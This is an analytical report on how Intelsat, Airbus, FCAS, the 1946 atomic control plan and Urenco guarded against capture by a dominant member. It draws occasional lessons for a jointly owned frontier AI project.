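It seems wrong to call this capture, because the other members had agreed to buy on price and quality and wanted a cheap service that worked. But they became dependent on American industry, and each contract gave American firms more experience for the next one.

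The permanent agreement, the 1971 *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, ended the weak link between quotas and contracts. It required Intelsat to hold open international tenders and choose the bid with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If two bids were equally good, Intelsat had to award the contract in the way that would encourage worldwide competition.

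### Why the United States gave up its majority

The 1964 arrangements included a timetable for renegotiating them. The committee had to report on permanent rules by 1 January 1969. The US government then had three months to call an international conference, and the members hoped to have the new rules in force by the start of 1970. The founders also agreed that any permanent system must let all members help determine general policy, but they did not say how many votes each member would have.

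The first conference met in Washington in February and March 1969 and left a preparatory committee to narrow the proposals. The second, a year later, made progress when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. A working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft, and the final conference settled the text in April and May 1971. The signing on 20 August 1971 ended "nearly three years of negotiation", according to *Live via Satellite*, a history of Comsat, which shows the Secretary of State and Comsat's president signing for the United States. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

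The United States had promised only to hold talks on new rules, and that promise alone did not require it to give anything up. The interim rules stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so a deadlock would have preserved the American majority indefinitely.

Forethought explains the concession as the second half of a bargain. In 1964 the United States wanted a quick agreement and control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite. The Europeans expected their technology to improve and wanted to bargain again when it had. American negotiators knew that they would have to pay for early control with promises about later, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. By 1969 they had most of what they had wanted from it. (Forethought suggests that a joint AI project could begin with a similar bargain.)

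The other members also had, or would soon have, alternatives to Intelsat. France and West Germany were planning their own communications satellites. In 1966 Edward Welsh, of the American government's space council, said he expected that unless Intelsat drew in such regional systems, "the international system will be the one which breaks up and fails". A NASA paper from the same year argued that Intelsat's health depended partly on its main members feeling like partners and not puppets. Both documents appear in the chapter in Butrica. A government could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, and a global network was worth little without ground stations in other countries.

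This suggests that the threat of rival systems mattered more than the promise. American officials were worrying about a breakup well before the conferences began, so they had a reason to keep the other members satisfied whether or not a treaty required talks. The promise still helped, because it set a date and made the United States responsible for calling the meeting. Without it, each government that wanted new rules would have had to persuade the others to start. The United States gave up a guaranteed majority, which few dominant members have done, and no vote under the interim rules could have forced it to.

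The United States kept the headquarters in Washington, and the 1971 agreement delayed the handover from Comsat by giving it a contract to manage the system for six more years. Until a Director General took office, Comsat answered directly to the new Board of Governors. A Secretary General could sit in on Comsat's major contract negotiations, but he could not take part in them or supervise the company.

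The agreement also set a timetable for the handover. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within a year, using reports by at least three consultants from different parts of the world. It had to make recommendations within four years, and the members had to adopt a structure within five. The Director General had to take office by the end of 1976 and would supervise Comsat from then on.

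The handover kept to its timetable. In January 1979, Intelsat announced that it would finish taking over its own management that week, according to NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1979* (2023). Comsat, which had been handing back its duties since 1973, went on selling technical and laboratory services to Intelsat under contract, but now as a supplier that Intelsat could in principle replace.

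### How the 1971 board votes

Intelsat's permanent agreement weighted each member's vote by how much it used the satellites for international traffic and a few kinds of domestic traffic, such as calls across the sea to a distant island. Ordinary domestic use raised a member's investment share but added no voting weight, so a large country could not increase its influence by routing its internal telephone calls through Intelsat.

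JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the article on Intelsat's Board of Governors, sets out the voting rules. No governor may cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote. If a member's use would entitle it to more, the other governors divide the excess equally among themselves, a rule the EUMETSAT convention lacks.

Equal division helps small members most, proportionally. Suppose the 1971 rules had applied to the 1964 quotas and each of the eighteen other founders had its own governor (in reality the smallest would have had to share one). The United States would fall from 61 to 40 per cent, and each of the others would gain 21 ÷ 18, or about 1.17 points. Britain would rise from 8.4 to 9.6 per cent, and Austria from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent, about seven times its original share.

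The cap alone would have left the United States with a veto. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the weighted vote, and when one member has 40 per cent the rest have only 60. The drafters solved this by providing a second way to pass a decision:

- At least four governors vote in favour, and together they have at least two-thirds of the weighted vote.
- All the governors except three, or more, vote in favour, whatever their weight.

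The first route requires four governors to agree, so a member with 40 per cent needs at least three others, who must together hold another 26.7 per cent. In the example with the 1964 quotas, Britain, France and West Germany would hold only 24.1 per cent, so the United States would need a fourth partner, such as Canada. The second route requires almost the whole board to agree.

To stop a decision, the same member must block both routes. Its own 40 per cent is enough to block the first. Blocking the second requires at least four governors to withhold their votes, so the member needs three others to join it.

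These three partners can be very small. In the example, the United States could block a decision with Austria, Ireland and Vatican City, which together had 0.6 per cent of the quotas. They would not have to vote no, because the second route counts votes in favour against the size of the whole board, so an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against. A rich government can probably persuade three small ones to stay silent more easily than it can get them to oppose all the others in public. The rule meant that the United States needed three partners to block a decision instead of being able to block it alone, and how much this matters depends on how hard those partners are to find.

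| What the United States could do | Under the 1964 rules | Under the 1971 rules, with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary decision alone | Yes, if there was a quorum | No |
| Pass an important decision | With 12.5 votes from others, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | With at least three other governors who bring 26.7% |
| Block an important decision alone | Yes | No, it needs three other governors |
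| Prevent a meeting by staying away | Yes | Only if three other governors also stay away |

Intelsat's two larger bodies gave the United States no extra weight. Each member had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, where governments sat, and in the Meeting of Signatories, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. (Forethought describes votes in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by usage, but the 1971 agreement gives each signatory one vote.) The board chose the Director General, and the Assembly had to confirm the choice. But the board made the most important decisions about building and running the satellites, so equal votes in the other two bodies did not give members equal power over Intelsat.

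On paper, these are very good rules against control by one member, but it is harder to show that they stopped anything. The cap matters only while a member's use exceeds 40 per cent, and the second route matters only while a member has more than a third of the votes. American dominance was already declining as more countries joined and built ground stations, and from the 1970s Intelsat also had to compete with domestic satellites. The United States therefore had less power to take over the organisation and less to gain from doing so.

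In the negotiations over the permanent agreement, the United States lost the argument on one issue it cared a great deal about, but it did not give way.

### Launches for European satellites

The United States wanted Intelsat to have the power to forbid members from setting up their own satellite systems, while the Europeans wanted to be free to build a regional one. Article XIV of the 1971 agreement came closer to the European position. A government that planned a separate international system had to consult the Assembly of Parties, which would consider whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. But the Assembly could only make recommendations.

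The satellites still needed a rocket, and in the West only the United States had one that was powerful and reliable enough. The founders had left rockets out of the consortium. Under the interim agreement, members did not share the cost of developing launchers, and the inventions they could use free of charge did not include launcher technology. The American government therefore set American launch policy, and no committee vote could change it.

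A presidential directive of September 1965 barred the United States from helping other countries develop communications satellites in ways that might compete with Intelsat. Foreign governments that wanted help had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. France and West Germany came up against this policy in 1968, when they asked NASA to launch two jointly built satellites called Symphonie. According to the chapter in Butrica, NASA replied that it would launch them for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The programme's directors took this to mean that the United States would refuse to launch a working commercial system.

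The Americans later used launches as leverage again, this time over the meaning of Article XIV. In October 1970, before the text was final, the State Department offered to launch European satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding. European officials took this to mean that a satellite could be stopped only if two-thirds of the members voted against it. In a second letter, in February 1971, the Americans required two-thirds to vote in favour. Intelsat then had 77 members. If all of them voted, a European satellite would need 26 supporters under the first offer, as the Europeans understood it, and 52 under the second.

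The United States set out its final position in a letter in September 1971, a few weeks after the signing. The letter, which is in the NASA collection *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, replaced the one of October 1970. The United States would launch a European regional satellite if two-thirds of the members approved it, and would treat their vote as binding. Under the treaty, the Assembly could only make recommendations, but anyone who needed an American rocket now had to follow them.

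France and West Germany looked for another way to launch Symphonie. Europe's rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union said it could not launch the satellites before 1976, which was too late. In June 1974 the two governments accepted the American conditions. They confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to comply with Intelsat's decisions if the satellites ever went into regular service.

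This is strong evidence of the limits of voting rules. The United States failed to get the result it wanted into the treaty, then obtained much of it by other means. It did not have to break the agreement, since nothing in it obliged a member to sell launches. The American motive was also not purely selfish. A European system might have taken business from the global network, and most of Intelsat's members were not European and had an interest in keeping that network strong. They might well have supported the American position in a vote, but the Europeans had negotiated for such votes to be only advisory.

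The launch monopoly did not last, partly because the United States had used it to impose conditions. In July 1973, European ministers approved the rocket that became Ariane. The chapter in Butrica treats the American conditions as one cause among several, along with French ambitions for independence and a deal that gave West Germany and Britain the projects they preferred. Ariane later won most of the world's commercial launches, but this took years and a great deal of money.

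### The ORBIT Act and privatisation

By 2000, Intelsat had become one supplier among many. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* dates serious competition from private companies to the late 1980s, and many more private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables followed. American competitors objected to Intelsat's treaty privileges, which included exemption from tax.

In March 2000, Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which set out how Intelsat should become a private company and made its access to the American market depend on whether it complied. According to *Tax Policy*, by Congress's audit office, GAO, the Act amended the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, the law that had created Comsat. The FCC, the American communications regulator, says it had to use detailed criteria from the ORBIT Act to decide whether the privatisation was good for competition. Intelsat had to give up its status as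 an intergovernmental organisation by a set date, and to sell enough shares to the public to dilute the existing owners substantially.

Intelsat's rules gave the United States no right to impose any of this. Changing the treaty required the agreement of two-thirds of the members in the Assembly of Parties, where the United States had one vote like every other member. But Congress could decide who sold satellite services in the United States, one of the world's largest markets, so the other members would put their business there at risk if they rejected its terms.

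On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred almost all its assets and liabilities to Intelsat, Ltd., a Bermuda holding company, and its subsidiaries. According to GAO, Intelsat lost its tax exemption and other privileges as an international organisation. The new company kept the satellites and customers, but the treaty's voting rules no longer governed the business.

The United States had a clear aim and a powerful means of pressure, and it got close to what it wanted, but the Act may not have decided whether Intelsat became private. Forethought reports that developed countries in general had stopped supporting the old arrangement. Competition had pushed prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat could not charge different prices in different places, it had to charge less in poor countries too. With the Cold War over, the United States also cared less about winning friends through cheap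 satellite links. The members might have privatised Intelsat without the Act, though perhaps more slowly and with different ownership rules.

The Act's influence is clearest in those terms. Congress set tests for the new company's ownership, and an American regulator judged whether the company had passed them. No other member's parliament had as much power over the result. The United States did not gain the right to run the company, however, and its influence fell short of capture if the other governments also wanted a private company. If most of them had wanted to keep the treaty organisation, they could have voted down privatisation in the Assembly, but their votes could not have kept the American market open.

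## Airbus: limiting what states may own and appoint

France, Germany and Spain own shares in today's Airbus alongside private investors. They have no council of their own there, unlike Intelsat's members, who cast weighted votes. The safeguards against any one of the three states taking control are limits on how many shares they may hold and whom they may appoint. In return, they keep a narrow veto over certain weapons businesses. The three governments accepted these terms in 2012, after they and their national firms had tried for four decades to keep control equal by other means.

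### The partnership of 1970

The partners in Airbus Industrie, the grouping that sold the early aircraft, kept their own factories, and each built a different part of the aircraft. According to Université populaire de Toulouse's *Airbus un empire politiquement intouchable*, their governments negotiated the division of work. France's Aérospatiale made the cockpit and central section, the German partner the fuselage, British Aerospace the wings and Spain's CASA the tail.

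From 1979, Aérospatiale and the German partner each held 37.9 per cent, British Aerospace 20 and CASA 4.2. No partner had a majority, and the large partners had to agree before a new aircraft could be launched. A takeover would also have gained a partner very little, because each relied on the others for parts of the aircraft. If Aérospatiale had seized the grouping's offices in Toulouse, it would still have needed British Aerospace to make the wings.

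The weakness was that each partner sold parts to a grouping it only partly owned, so each had a reason to overcharge. If the partners shared costs in proportion to ownership, Aérospatiale would receive the whole of any extra euro it charged for a cockpit but bear only 37.9 cents of it as an owner, gaining 62.1 cents at the others' expense. CASA, the smallest owner, had the strongest reason to overcharge because it would gain 95.8 cents. The partners also kept their real costs largely to themselves.

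Each partner could also have stopped production by withholding its parts. This gave each one a veto it could use alone, though the voting rules didn't include it. Partners probably held back because using the veto would have idled their own factories too.

### EADS and equal shares

The merger of 2000 that created EADS, later renamed Airbus, removed much of the conflict between owner and supplier. The founders now kept France and Germany equal through shareholdings. According to EADS's *Registration Document 2012*, the main German shareholder, controlled by the carmaker Daimler, and the main French one, shared by the French state and the media group Lagardère, each held 183,337,704 shares, or 22.35 per cent of the capital, at the end of 2011.

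The French and German sides pooled their votes with those of Spain's state holding company in a Dutch partnership. The partnership had 50.36 per cent of the votes, so it could outvote all other shareholders whenever the French and German sides agreed.

The two sides protected this equality even when one of them wanted to sell. In 2007 Daimler passed a 7.5 per cent economic interest to Dedalus, a group of German investors, but kept voting those shares, so the German side's votes did not fall. Daimler and the investors confirmed the arrangement at the Federal Chancellery in 2010.

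The founders extended the same principle to the top jobs. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. In 2005 a quarrel over whether Noël Forgeard, the French candidate, should become sole chief executive held up the appointments for months. A year later EADS announced long delays to the A380 because wiring from Hamburg did not fit the planes being assembled in Toulouse, partly because engineers at the two sites used different versions of the same design software. Forgeard resigned within weeks of the announcement.

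In July 2007 Chancellor Angela Merkel and President Nicolas Sarkozy met in Toulouse and announced that the company would have one chairman and one chief executive instead of two of each. The governments still divided the posts evenly between the two countries. Louis Gallois, a Frenchman, became chief executive, and Rüdiger Grube, a German, became chairman. Another German, Tom Enders, took over the airliner division.

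### The merger that governments stopped

In September 2012 EADS and the British defence company BAE Systems confirmed they were discussing a merger. EADS shareholders would have owned 60 per cent of the combined group and BAE shareholders 40 per cent. The companies ended the talks on 10 October, saying they could not reconcile the interests of the governments involved. Britain wanted to limit French and German state influence, France did not want to rule out buying more shares, and Germany wanted equality with France. Press accounts at the time held the German government mostly responsible for the failure of the talks.

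Germany had this influence with only a small indirect stake. The figures in the registration document imply that German public bodies then owned about 35 per cent of Dedalus, which gave them an economic interest of roughly 2.6 per cent in EADS, and Daimler cast the votes attached to it. The German government's influence must have come mainly from other sources. Daimler had a strong position in the shareholder pact and reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Germany was also a large customer for military aircraft, and a defence merger against its wishes would have put future orders at risk. A limit on state shareholdings would not have removed these sources of influence.

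The merger had private opponents too. BAE's largest shareholder, the fund manager Invesco, had criticised it publicly, and Lagardère had asked for better terms, so it might have failed even if every government had supported it. But the companies withdrew before any shareholder vote and gave the governments as the reason. This is good evidence that a government could stop a major decision at EADS, but weaker evidence that its power to do so came from a formal veto.

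### The settlement of 2012 and 2013

Less than two months later, on 5 December 2012, the core shareholders agreed to replace the pact of 2000. The failed merger was one cause. Another was that Daimler had agreed in principle a year earlier to sell part of its holding to KfW, a German state bank.

Under the main terms set out in EADS (2012), France and Germany would each hold about 12 per cent of the company and Spain about 4 per cent, and no shareholder or group of directors would have a veto. A board committee would propose the board's twelve members, at least eight of them independent. FlightGlobal reported that France and Germany were giving up vetoes over management decisions, and that the company would probably drop its second headquarters in Munich and concentrate in Toulouse. On 27 March 2013 shareholders approved all fifteen resolutions that the change required (EADS, 2013).

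The three states together may hold no more than 28 per cent of Airbus because Dutch law normally requires shareholders who reach 30 per cent of the votes, alone or in concert, to offer to buy the whole company. The states promised one another to sell down within 30 days if they crossed that line. Breaking the promise could oblige the three governments to bid for the other 70 per cent, which deters them more than a promise alone would.

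A second limit bars any shareholder from holding more than 15 per cent, alone or in concert with others. A shareholder who exceeds the limit has two weeks to sell the excess. After that, the excess shares go to an independent Dutch foundation, which must eventually sell them. The shareholder still receives the dividends on those shares but loses the votes. There was reason to worry about outsiders, since a Russian state bank had bought 5.04 per cent of EADS in 2006.

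The foundation votes the shares mechanically to reflect how the other shareholders voted. If a shareholder has 20 per cent and the foundation copies all the other votes in proportion, including that shareholder's, the 5 excess votes don't affect the result. The shareholder then has 15 votes out of an effective 95, or 15.8 per cent. If the foundation copies only the remaining shareholders, the shareholder has exactly 15 per cent.

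The 15 per cent limit restrains the founding states less than other shareholders. The founding states act in concert and together hold more than 15 per cent, so the articles exempt them as a group. The articles also exempt the French state's holding company individually because of the stake it held when they took effect, which was on 2 April 2013 according to Airbus (2021). France's agreement with Germany keeps its stake near 12 per cent. A separate contract between the two states strengthens that agreement by removing the individual exemption of a state that leaves it without good cause. If France left in order to buy more shares, it would therefore come under the same 15 per cent limit as other shareholders.

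### Who sits on the board

EADS says that the new pact gives the three states no right to designate directors. France and Germany can refuse some candidates but may not propose them. Each government's consent is needed for three outside directors of a subsidiary that holds sensitive military assets. Two of each three also sit on the main board, so four of its twelve directors need the consent of one government or the other.

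If either of these security agreements ends, the pact lets the state concerned propose two directors, and the other two states must do their best to get them appointed. This gives the company a reason to keep the agreements in force. Airbus' *Internal Rules Board of Directors* (2021) still referred to both.

The four directors cannot stop the board from acting by staying away. According to Airbus' *Powers*, ten directors must attend when the board appoints or dismisses the chairman or chief executive, moves the headquarters or spends more than €800 million. If too few attend, a second meeting needs only eight, the number left without these four.

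According to an Airbus filing reproduced by FinancialReports, the board should also keep the existing balance of nationalities among directors, in line with where the main plants are. The board Airbus proposed to its shareholders in April 2026 had four Germans, three French, two Britons (one of them also American), a Spaniard, a Dane and a Norwegian. The chairman, René Obermann, is German and the chief executive, Guillaume Faury, is French. No published rule reserves either post for a nationality. Since 2007 a German and a Frenchman have usually held one each, but Frenchmen held both from April 2019 to April 2020.

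### What the states can still block

At the end of 2025, France and Germany each held 11 per cent of Airbus, Spain held 4 and other investors held 74, according to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026). The states' holdings are too small to pass a decision, but they may be able to block one, depending on the threshold and on how many other shareholders vote. If a decision needs a share *q* of the votes cast, a holding *h* can block it when turnout is below *h*/(1 − *q*).

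| Decision | Support needed | France or Germany alone, 11% | France and Germany, 22% | All three states, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resolution | More than half of votes cast | Only if turnout is 22% or less | Only if turnout is 44% or less | Only if turnout is 52% or less |
| Some changes to the articles, and new share issues above €500 million that bypass existing holders | 75% of votes cast | Only if turnout is below 44% | If turnout is below 88% | At any turnout |
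| Takeover by a bidder exempt from the 15% limit | Holders of 80% of shares accept | Only if others with more than 9% also refuse | Yes | Yes |

The thresholds in the registration document leave the states with a good deal of defensive power. Nobody can take over Airbus and escape the 15 per cent limit if France and Germany both object. Their opposition could also block a merger that Airbus planned to pay for with a large issue of new shares.

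The pact also lets France or Germany block some changes to the company's rules, although no shareholder has a veto under those rules. When shareholders vote on changing the articles or the board's rules, all three states must vote against the change unless France and Germany have agreed to support it. If the change needs 75 per cent approval, the three states' combined 26 per cent is enough to defeat it. This makes the settlement hard to undo, even for a state that later regrets it.

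### Ring-fencing

In return for giving up general control, the governments wanted firm guarantees on the few things they cared about most. The company provided these by ring-fencing, which means placing listed assets in a separate unit and letting the state restrict only what happens to that unit. The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012) reports that the French presidency welcomed both the balance with Germany and the stronger protection of French defence interests.

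France's rights over ballistic missiles are the most extensive. If an outsider acquires more than 15 per cent of the company, or if the company considers selling the missile business, France has a veto, followed by a call option, which is a right to buy that business. It can also oppose any transfer of the missile assets. Similar terms cover France's air-launched nuclear weapons at MBDA, a missile maker that EADS partly owned. The registration document describes no German right to buy and records only a promise to negotiate a security agreement with Spain.

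Most of Airbus's business falls outside this bargain. In 2025 airliners brought in 70 per cent of its revenue and helicopters 12 per cent. The defence and space division brought in the other 18 per cent, and only part of that division is on any state's list. If France bought the missile business, Airbus would still make airliners.

France seems never to have publicly used the option, so the ring-fence is largely untested against a hostile buyer. Its effect on the governments is clearer. They signed the security agreements as part of the settlement in which they gave up their wider vetoes, and France would probably not have given up its vetoes without such an agreement.

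Suppose two governments own a company whose only valuable asset is a frontier AI model. Each government's list would contain one item, the model weights. A veto over their use would cover most decisions about customers, research and computers, so it would in effect be a general veto. Both governments would also have the right to buy the same asset. Unlike a missile factory, the weights can be copied, so each government could take a copy, which would resolve the conflict but end joint control.

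The governments could list actions instead of assets. Each might have a veto over moving the weights, selling them or using them in weapons, while the board decided on prices, hiring and ordinary research without facing a veto. The owners would have to agree in advance where research ends and military use begins, and with a general-purpose model they would probably argue about it often.

### FCAS, where the whole aircraft was sensitive

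The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a joint programme of France, Germany and Spain to develop a new fighter, drones to fly with it and a "combat cloud", a network linking the aircraft. In 2019 Dassault Aviation and Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud, according to *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* (UA.News, citing AeroTime).

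This resembled the division of work in 1970, but the partners never settled what it meant to lead. When Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries, so it had a majority if the partners were counted by country but was only equal to Dassault if they were counted by company. Dassault wanted effective control over the fighter, while Airbus and German industry objected to losing their say in decisions. Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* reports that Dassault sought 80 per cent of the project and that Germany expected equal shares under the existing agreements.

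France would have found it hard to ring-fence its most sensitive interest. It needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany had neither requirement. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the new fighter must carry France's next nuclear missile in 2050 and therefore has to fly conventional missions by 2040. Ring-fencing the missile would not have protected that plan, because the aircraft's weight, shape and timetable all depended on it.

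France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter in June 2026. In July President Emmanuel Macron confirmed the end of the joint aircraft and engine, though work on the combat cloud continues. France is now developing its own fighter, and Bellanger said any foreign partners would not be "structural" to it, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). Germany expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027 what to do next. It could back a project that Airbus has started with seven German firms, or try to join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan. Faury has said that joining that programme is possible, according to Antena 3's *După eșecul proiectului franco-german, Airbus ar putea intra în consorțiul Marii Britanii*.

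Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies, saying the founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts. He had an interest in blaming them, because the governments had set the conflicting requirements. But his point about contracts seems right, because seven years after dividing the work, the companies were still arguing about who could overrule whom.

No partner took control of FCAS, but the programme still failed because neither side would accept the other's terms and both could leave. A partner that believes it can do the job alone has less reason to accept equal control. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, said French industry could develop a fighter for well below €50 billion.

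### The planned satellite company

In October 2025 Airbus, Thales and Italy's Leonardo signed a memorandum to combine their satellite businesses. They announced that Airbus would own 35 per cent of the new company and the other two 32.5 per cent each, under joint control. They hoped it would start in 2027. Airbus said in its 2025 results that it was making progress towards setting up the company, which therefore has no record to judge yet.

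The design avoids one difficulty of FCAS, because the partners plan to combine whole businesses in one company instead of dividing the work between firms that remain rivals. The shares are also well balanced. If the owners voted by simple majority, any two could outvote the third, so Airbus's extra 2.5 percentage points would give it no more voting power than the others.

But the French state owns about a quarter of Thales as well as 11 per cent of Airbus. If it could direct both, it would control 67.5 per cent of the satellite company, and Leonardo, whose largest shareholder is the Italian state, would be in a permanent minority. Leonardo's protection depends on whether France can direct Airbus, so the limits that France and Germany accepted in 2012 now matter to Italy too. Joint control should help if it means that large decisions need the agreement of all three companies. The partners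 will probably also need ring-fences for military satellites, which may cover a much larger part of the business than they do at Airbus.

### Why neither state took control

Between 1970 and 2013, Airbus went from a partnership of suppliers to a voting pool and then to a company with capped state holdings. Neither France nor Germany took control under any of these arrangements. The French and German sides had equal holdings throughout, which suggests that this balance explains why neither took control better than any particular rule does.

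Germany's behaviour in 2012 also suggests that it did not trust the new limits alone to restrain France. When Daimler wanted to sell shares, the German government spent money to have KfW and other public bodies hold 10.2 per cent. The pact then committed both states to staying as close as possible to 12 per cent.

Private ownership probably does more than parity between the state holdings to restrain the two governments when they agree. Before 2013 their voting pool had a majority, and private investors, with almost half the shares, could not prevent deadlocks or paired chief executives. Now other investors own 74 per cent, and the states need the support of many of them to pass anything. Parity does not explain why the two states together stopped running the company. The rules support both parity and private ownership, because they keep the state holdings equal and make it expensive to raise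 them.

FCAS provides some evidence that an 11 per cent holding did not let France direct Airbus on a matter of great national importance. Airbus resisted Dassault's claim to lead the programme and then helped to start a German-backed alternative, although France owned as much of Airbus as Germany did and a Frenchman ran the company. But there is no public record of France trying to use its position as a shareholder. Germany also wanted Airbus to resist, so the case can't separate the effect of Airbus's rules from that of the balance between France and Germany.

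Equal holdings were possible because France and Germany had aerospace industries of roughly similar size and could each afford to match the other. In Intelsat in 1964, no other member came close to the American share. A joint AI project that began with American companies and computers would probably start out more like Intelsat than Airbus.

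## Placing facilities in several countries

The early Airbus partners divided the work mainly to keep their own factories busy, but doing so also protected against a takeover. Other founders have sought this protection deliberately through distributed siting, which means placing essential facilities in several countries so that no host state can seize them all.

### What a host gets when it seizes its part

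Facilities in different countries may be duplicates. If a host seizes one of three equal power stations, it gets a third of the electricity and the other owners keep two-thirds. They can carry on, and the host gains no ability that they lack.

The facilities may instead make different parts that are useless alone, like the cockpits and wings of the early Airbus. A host that takes over its facility then gains less than it would if the facilities were duplicates, at least until it learns to make the missing parts. But any host can stop production for everybody.

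Governments also divide work among themselves simply to create jobs. One country gets the only control centre, and the rest get training offices or contracts for cables that many firms could supply. The host of the control centre can seize it and replace everything else within months, even though the project has sites in several countries.

| Arrangement | What the seizing host can run | What the others can run |
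|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Its own share | The rest |
| Complementary parts | Nothing, until it replaces the missing parts | Nothing, until they replace the seized part |
| Work shared out for jobs | Everything, if it has the essential facility | Nothing, until they build a new one |

### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

In early 1946, all the plants that made atomic explosives were in the United States. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every dangerous atomic facility in the world. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the State Department committee they worked for.

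The consultants relied on a "strategic balance" in the location of the plants, which the Authority's charter would lay down. If a state seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil, other states would have similar ones on theirs and need not fall behind. The consultants did not expect guards to protect the plants, writing that a United Nations force could be little more than a token against the host country's army.

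The argument is about time. Let *m* be the months a state needs to make bombs with a seized plant, *d* the months before other states notice and decide to respond, and *r* the months they then need to make their own. The first state is alone in having bombs for *d* + *r* − *m* months. If the others have similar plants, *r* is about equal to *m*, and the lead is only *d*. Suppose everyone needs twelve months to make bombs and the others respond after one. With plants of their own, they are one month behind. If they must first spend three years building plants, they are 37 months behind. (The numbers are invented.)

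This requires quick detection and comparable plants in other states willing to use them. A country with no plant would still depend on its allies. Soldiers occupying a plant with an international staff would be easy to notice, and the consultants called such a seizure a clear signal of warlike intent. A slow theft of material would be much harder to detect.

The other states also need time to respond. The consultants wanted to keep stockpiles small and, where possible, to denature the material, making it unsuitable for bombs without further processing. This would lengthen *m* and *r* together, so it would not shorten the first state's lead, but it would give governments more months to negotiate or to attack the seized plant before anyone had a weapon.

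The plan would have balanced plants across countries only at the end. While the Authority built plants elsewhere, the existing ones would have stayed in the United States, and the consultants assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. Other governments would have had to accept years of dependence on American goodwill before the balance was reached. Spreading the plants could have stopped one state from gaining a monopoly, but it would also have put dangerous plants in countries that had none. If the Authority had then collapsed, several states could have started an arms race at once.

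Nobody tested the plan. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present it to the United Nations, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected his version, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946). The plan therefore explains the theory well but doesn't show that it works.

### A host with half the capacity

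Suppose a consortium's sites have 100 units of capacity. One host has 50 units on its territory, as the United States might in an AI project, and seizes them. The other members have 50 left, either at a single site or at five 10-unit sites, each in a different country.

| What happens | Others have one site: host v. others | Others have five sites: host v. others |
|---|---|---|
| The host seizes its half | 50 v. 50 | 50 v. 50 |
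| An attack or accident then closes one of the others' sites | 50 v. 0 | 50 v. 40 |
| Instead, the state hosting one of those sites joins the seizing host | 100 v. 0 | 60 v. 40 |
| A job needs 40 units in one place | Both can do it | Only the seizing host can |

The seizure alone leaves the host and the other members with equal capacity, whether the others keep theirs at one site or five. Having five sites helps if something else goes wrong, because the others then lose 10 units instead of 50. But small sites may be no use for a large job that can't run over the links between them. The others also match the host only if all five countries work together, since each has a fifth of the host's capacity.

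The other members need more than half the total capacity if they are to match the host's capacity after losing one of their own sites. If they have *n* equal sites, the host's share can be at most (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), which is a third for two sites and about 44 per cent for five. This limit approaches half as the number of sites grows but never reaches it, so if a consortium lets one host have 50 per cent, the others will fall behind it if they lose even one site.

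All this assumes that the facilities duplicate one another. If the host's half includes a step that nobody else can perform, the others may be unable to run any of their 50 units of equipment.

Even with perfect duplicates, the host has 50 working units after the seizure and can use them without anyone's consent. Spreading facilities across countries limits the host's lead over the others, but not how it uses the units it seized. The potential harm depends on the type of facility. A country with half of a weather service could do little harm with it, but a country with half of the world's atomic plants could make a great many bombs.

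### Urenco

Urenco uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed on the joint venture in 1969, and each promised to build its own pilot plant, according to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. They signed the Treaty of Almelo the following year.

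The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives each of the three countries the right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government must approve where major installations are built, and all its decisions must be unanimous. Two governments therefore cannot decide by themselves to put the plants on their own territory and leave the third with none.

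The governments also promised not to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership, and two other rules reduce the temptation to break away. The joint companies must do their best to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries, even if this means building new capacity. They must fill the order if the customer's country provides any extra money that the companies and the other governments won't. A government that wants more enriched uranium can therefore pay for it instead of seizing a plant and losing its partners.

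Urenco now has plants in four countries. Most of the capacities below come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). The Capenhurst figure is older and comes from Urenco's *Enrichment services and fuel cycle products*. The last column is based on the assumption that this figure stays the same. Capacities are in tonnes of separative work, the usual measure of enrichment.

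| Plant | Host state | Tonnes a year, 2025 or 2026 | Tonnes a year, planned by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almelo | Netherlands | 5,100 (29%) | 6,600 (30%) |
| Eunice | United States | 4,650 (26%) | 7,100 (32%) |
| Capenhurst | Britain | 4,500 (25%) | 4,500 (21%) |
| Gronau | Germany | 3,400 (19%) | 3,700 (17%) |

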